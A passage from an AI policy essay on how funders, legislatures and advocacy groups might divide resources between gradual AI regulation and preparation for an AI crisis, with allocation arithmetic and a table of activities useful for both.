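If the field spends everything on preparation, *x* is 1 and both terms are zero. Even excellent drafts would be useless, because no agency could carry them out and no official would understand them. If the field spends nothing on preparation, it keeps *B* but gives up everything it could have gained from a crisis. The first few dollars of preparation would then be especially productive, because institutions would already exist to use the drafts. The best split therefore lies between the extremes.

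With this change, the targets of 14%, 20% and 50% fall to about 10%, 13% and 25%. The effect is much larger for people who are very confident in a crisis. For someone who is certain that a usable crisis will come and thinks that *A* is ten times *B*, the share falls from 99% to 47%. The share never rises above half, however high *p* and *A* are. A different equation would put this ceiling elsewhere, but there should be some ceiling because a plan needs somebody able to carry it out.

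### Which work serves both aims?

Work that helps both in ordinary years and in a crisis should usually get money first. The formula then applies only to the remaining money. For example, a funder with $10 million might put $5 million into this shared work. With a 20% target for specialised preparation, the funder would then give $1 million of the remainder to that preparation and $4 million to gradual regulation.

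*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, offers a way to find such work. CFG's evaluators judged how more than forty policy options for Europe would perform in five possible futures. In one, AI progress levels off. In another, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps a pause. The evaluators kept twenty options that did well in all five, and flagged those that at least three of them thought could do significant harm in a particular future.

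Several of the CFG options that evaluators judged most urgent would help both strategies. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and funding basic research on AI safety. CFG considers hiring the experts a condition for everything else, since no agency can carry out the other measures without them. Some of the twenty options, such as a unified European capital market, are mainly about competitiveness and have little to do with either strategy. CFG also warns governments not to pick and choose among its proposals, but that is hard to avoid on a limited budget.

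The same kind of test gives a rough sorting of the activities discussed so far:

| Activity | Use in an ordinary year | Use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Evidence of which rules are failing | Early warning and a known contact |
| Technical staff in government | Writing and enforcing standards | Advice on what to switch off |
| Capacity to evaluate models | Checks on developers' claims | Repeating an attack and testing the repair |
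| Contacts between experts in different countries | Shared test methods | Fast, informal warnings |
| Rules on AI in hiring and credit | Protection for applicants | Very little |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Protection against deception | Some help with fake news footage |
| Rehearsed shutdown procedure | Very little | Faster containment |
| Treaty text held in reserve | A starting point for informal talks | A basis for fast negotiation |

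Some work that serves both approaches is possible even where companies or governments resist stronger rules. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outside groups could watch public AI services for unusual behaviour, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm. Companies that don't want to reveal secrets to competitors could begin with anonymous or combined incident reports. Both sources would give only a partial view, but a regulator could use either next year, and an emergency team could use the same data during an attack.

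Grant applicants can describe almost any project as serving both gradual regulation and catastrophe preparation. A funder can check this by asking who would use the result next month and who would use it on the first day of a crisis. An incident database, for example, fails the second test if the officer on duty overnight cannot log in to it.

A few activities help one strategy at the expense of the other. Strict enforcement can make companies less willing to report problems, because a report may lead to a fine. Aviation has partly solved this problem. NASA collects confidential reports of unsafe incidents from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI law could likewise protect companies that report incidents promptly and punish those that hide them. Mengesha's suggestion of lighter regulation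 for companies with good crisis plans risks weakening regulation to improve preparation.

Legislative bargains can also set the two strategies against each other. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, would combine a federal emergency power with limits on state rules. A supporter of crisis preparation might accept that exchange, but a supporter of gradual regulation would object that states could no longer improve on a federal law that Congress may not revisit for a decade. Because the two strategies complement each other, there is a reason to reject the exchange unless the federal reporting system is at least as good as the state systems it replaces.

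### What should different organisations do?

A foundation should look at what the whole field spends rather than balance its own grants. If the field is well below its target, one foundation could reasonably give all its new money to preparation, even though the field as a whole should not. It would have to talk to other funders first. In the earlier example, preparation was about $10 million short of a 14% target. If three foundations each gave $10 million without consulting the others, preparation's share would rise to 27%.

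Foundations, unlike campaign groups, don't need to win a vote this year, so they can also pay for work whose value may not appear for a decade. Good early grants would fund a standard alert message, a lawyer's review of an existing draft for faults, or a joint exercise for a developer, a cloud company and a hospital. Grants for drafts should run for several years and cover regular revisions. A foundation could also approve an emergency fund in advance, so that investigators and independent experts could start work within two days of a disaster instead of waiting for the next board meeting.

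American tax law pushes private foundations in the same direction. It heavily taxes the money they spend on lobbying but exempts nonpartisan research. A foundation can therefore fund a study of emergency powers more easily than a campaign to enact them. It should take legal advice on any work that might count as lobbying.

For a legislature, votes and staff time are scarcer than money. It should spend most of both on ordinary laws, starting with those that would also help in a crisis, such as reporting duties, rules on keeping logs and a larger budget for technical staff. Public bodies start with little funding. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which they estimate is less than the major developers spend in a week. Legislators may also have to change civil service pay scales, because a bigger budget won't attract experts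 unless the agency can offer competitive salaries.

A narrow emergency power with firm limits should come next, because only a legislature can create a new legal power and it has to do so before the disaster. A reserve bill for the aftermath needs far less work, since one committee lawyer could maintain it in a few weeks a year with help from outside experts. State legislatures can leave treaties alone and make sure the office receiving incident reports is staffed at night. A national legislature also has to decide which agency would speak to foreign governments.

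A small advocacy group should specialise in what it already does well rather than copy the field's 14% share. For a group of five, that share is about three and a half working days a week between them, which is too little to run a serious programme of exercises but enough to disrupt a campaign. A group that knows committee staff should keep working on current bills, because it would also need those relationships after a disaster. Two planning days twice a year for all five people would use less than 2% of their time and should be enough for a basic runbook.

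A group of engineers with no political contacts might spend nearly all its time on a severity scale or a test of shutdown procedures, if an agency, hospital or company has already agreed to use the result. Without such a partner, the work could easily go unused.

Unlike governments, small groups can move everyone to a new task in a morning. A group of five doesn't need to keep one person waiting for a disaster if all five know what they would do when it came. Their runbook should list the ordinary work they would put aside that week and what they would continue, such as work on a bill about to get its final vote.
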